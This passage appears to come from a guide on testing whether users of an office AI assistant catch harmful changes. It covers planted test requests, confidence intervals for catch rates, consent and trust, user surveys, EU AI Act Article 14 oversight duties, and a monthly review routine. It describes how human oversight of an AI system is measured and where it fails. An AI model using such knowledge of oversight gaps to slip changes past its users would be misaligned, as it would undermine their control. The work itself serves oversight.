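Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the interval is (0.798 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or about 60% to 86%, so the true catch rate could be mediocre or quite good.

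If the team catches 26 of 40 the next month, the rate falls to 65%, with an interval of about 50% to 78%. The two intervals overlap so much that the fall could easily be chance. If the true rate fell from 75% to 65%, a standard comparison of two months would detect it only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 330 tests before the fall and 330 after, or more than eight months of testing each. With 40 tests a month, the team could reliably detect only a fall to about 45%.

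The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the formula treats the 40 answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. Some people read carefully and others approve everything.

Scores for individual users are even less reliable. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. At two tests a month, one user would take more than four years to see 100 tests. Scores with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends combining data over time and using a large, representative set of planted items.

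A company with 10,000 users could give each of them one test every six months and collect about 1,700 results a month. That would be enough to measure a 75% catch rate to within about 2 percentage points, with little extra work for anyone.

### Consent, extra work and trust

The office assistant's user gets 10 approval requests and 20 quiet notices a month. Two planted requests and two planted notices would raise the total from 30 to 34. The extra reading takes only a few minutes, but nearly 12% of the messages would be tests, compared with 1% to 4% of bags at airports. Frequent tests might also make people more alert, so the measured catch rate would overstate how much they catch in months without tests.

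Before they start, people should know that the program sometimes plants harmless changes, but not when it will do so. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the screeners knew about the tests. Users should also be able to opt out, but careless reviewers may be more likely to do so, which would make users as a whole look more careful than they are. Employees may not feel free to refuse, so an employer should see only results for the whole team.

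Trust is harder to protect, because the notices are supposed to be an accurate account of what the assistant has done, and a planted notice gives a false one until the program reveals the test. Users might start to doubt genuine notices, or refuse a real harmful change because they assume it is another test, without asking where it came from. Revealing each test promptly should help with both problems. Airport screening is a poor guide here because checking for threats is a screener's job, while an office worker may respond to the tests by turning the assistant off.

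### Asking people just after a message

Planted tests show what people miss but not why. Experience sampling, in which researchers ask people about something immediately after it happens, can help. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just encountered a real security warning. People gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings, depending on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that designers need to fix a range of smaller misunderstandings.

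That is evidence against blaming every ignored message on fatigue. But most Chrome users rarely see such warnings, while the office assistant sends more than one message a day. People also can't report habituation reliably, because they don't notice it happening.

Harbach's survey of Chrome users shows the practical limits of surveying people. Chrome invited people about five seconds after they had dealt with a permission request, and no more than once every 180 days. Even so soon afterward, 8% of those who had allowed a request chose "can't remember what I did" as a reason. Only 1.1% of those invited took part in the questionnaire about reasons. Among people asked about notification requests, 2.9% of those who had allowed the request took part, but only 0.4% of those who had ignored it did, even though theirs is the inattention a designer would most want to understand.

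An assistant could ask, "What will the assistant do differently after this change?" and offer a few answers. Each survey is another interruption, so the assistant should limit them. Android Central's *Submit feedback on your browsing experience with Google's latest Chrome extension* describes a Google survey tool with a maximum of two requests a day and four a week. Four a week would increase this assistant's messages by more than half, so one a month is more reasonable.

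### What EU law requires of human oversight

In the European Union, a low catch rate could become a legal problem for high-risk AI systems, because Article 14 of the AI Act sets rules for human oversight of them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. The rules probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only manages mail and meetings, but they could cover one that ranks job applicants.

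Article 14(1), quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. Article 14(4), in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated. Only one of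 the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so designers have no official standard for testing oversight.

Suppose the overseers of a high-risk system approve 97% of its requests and catch only 14% of planted harmful ones. On a lenient reading of Article 14(4), the provider could still comply. The article covers what the provider must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", and sets no minimum catch rate. It requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but not that they avoid it. On this reading, a provider that has supplied clear evidence, training and a way to intervene has done its part, even if overseers use these badly.

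On a stricter reading, the provider would fail because Article 14(1) requires a system that people can oversee effectively. Overseers who miss six in seven harmful changes are not overseeing the system effectively, however much information they receive. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

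The stricter reading is more convincing when the design causes the failure, for example if the same people catch far more when requests are fewer or clearer. The lenient one is more convincing when one overseer does badly but colleagues using the same interface do well. Under either reading, the approval rate is weak evidence and planted tests would be much better. Their results could also be used against a provider, which may discourage companies from running them. But a company without tests would struggle to show that its oversight works.

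### A monthly routine

The table gives a routine for the 20-person team. The thresholds are judgement calls, and a team should choose its own before seeing any results.

| What to measure each month | Result that should prompt action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for planted notices, and the share of real notices that users act on | Users catch fewer than half of the planted notices and act on fewer than 1 in 20 real ones | Send fewer notices |
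| Catch rate for planted approval requests, by kind of change | The whole 95% interval is below 50%, even after the team has tried fewer and clearer requests | Take the decision away from the user |
| Wrongly rejected harmless changes | More than 1 in 5 | Rewrite the request or offer a narrower version of the change |
| Time to reversal and recall of recent changes | The median reversal takes longer than the interval between digests, or recall is close to guessing | Shorten the digest and move heavily used entries to the top |
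| Real harmful changes that someone found late | One serious case | Investigate immediately |

Except for serious cases, the team should base its decisions on the past three months combined. If the team caught 90 of 120 planted requests, the interval would be about 67% to 82%, much narrower than for a single month.

About 2 of the office assistant's 20 monthly notices concern harmful changes, so even careful users would take no action on most of them. The team should therefore send fewer notices only if users also miss most of the planted ones. In that case, it should move the least useful kinds of notice into the digest, but turn any kind that reports serious changes into an approval request. It should then check whether users catch more of the planted notices that remain. If they don't, volume was probably not the main problem, and the team should look at wording and timing.

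Suppose users catch only 12 of 40 planted requests to let the assistant send mail without review. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 18% to 45%, so they are probably approving most of the bad requests. The program should then treat requests of this kind like other high-risk changes that users can't judge, and either block them or send them to someone qualified. Users can still forbid this kind of change altogether, since that doesn't require them to spot the bad requests. The team can return the decision to users if they do clearly better with a redesigned request in a separate trial.
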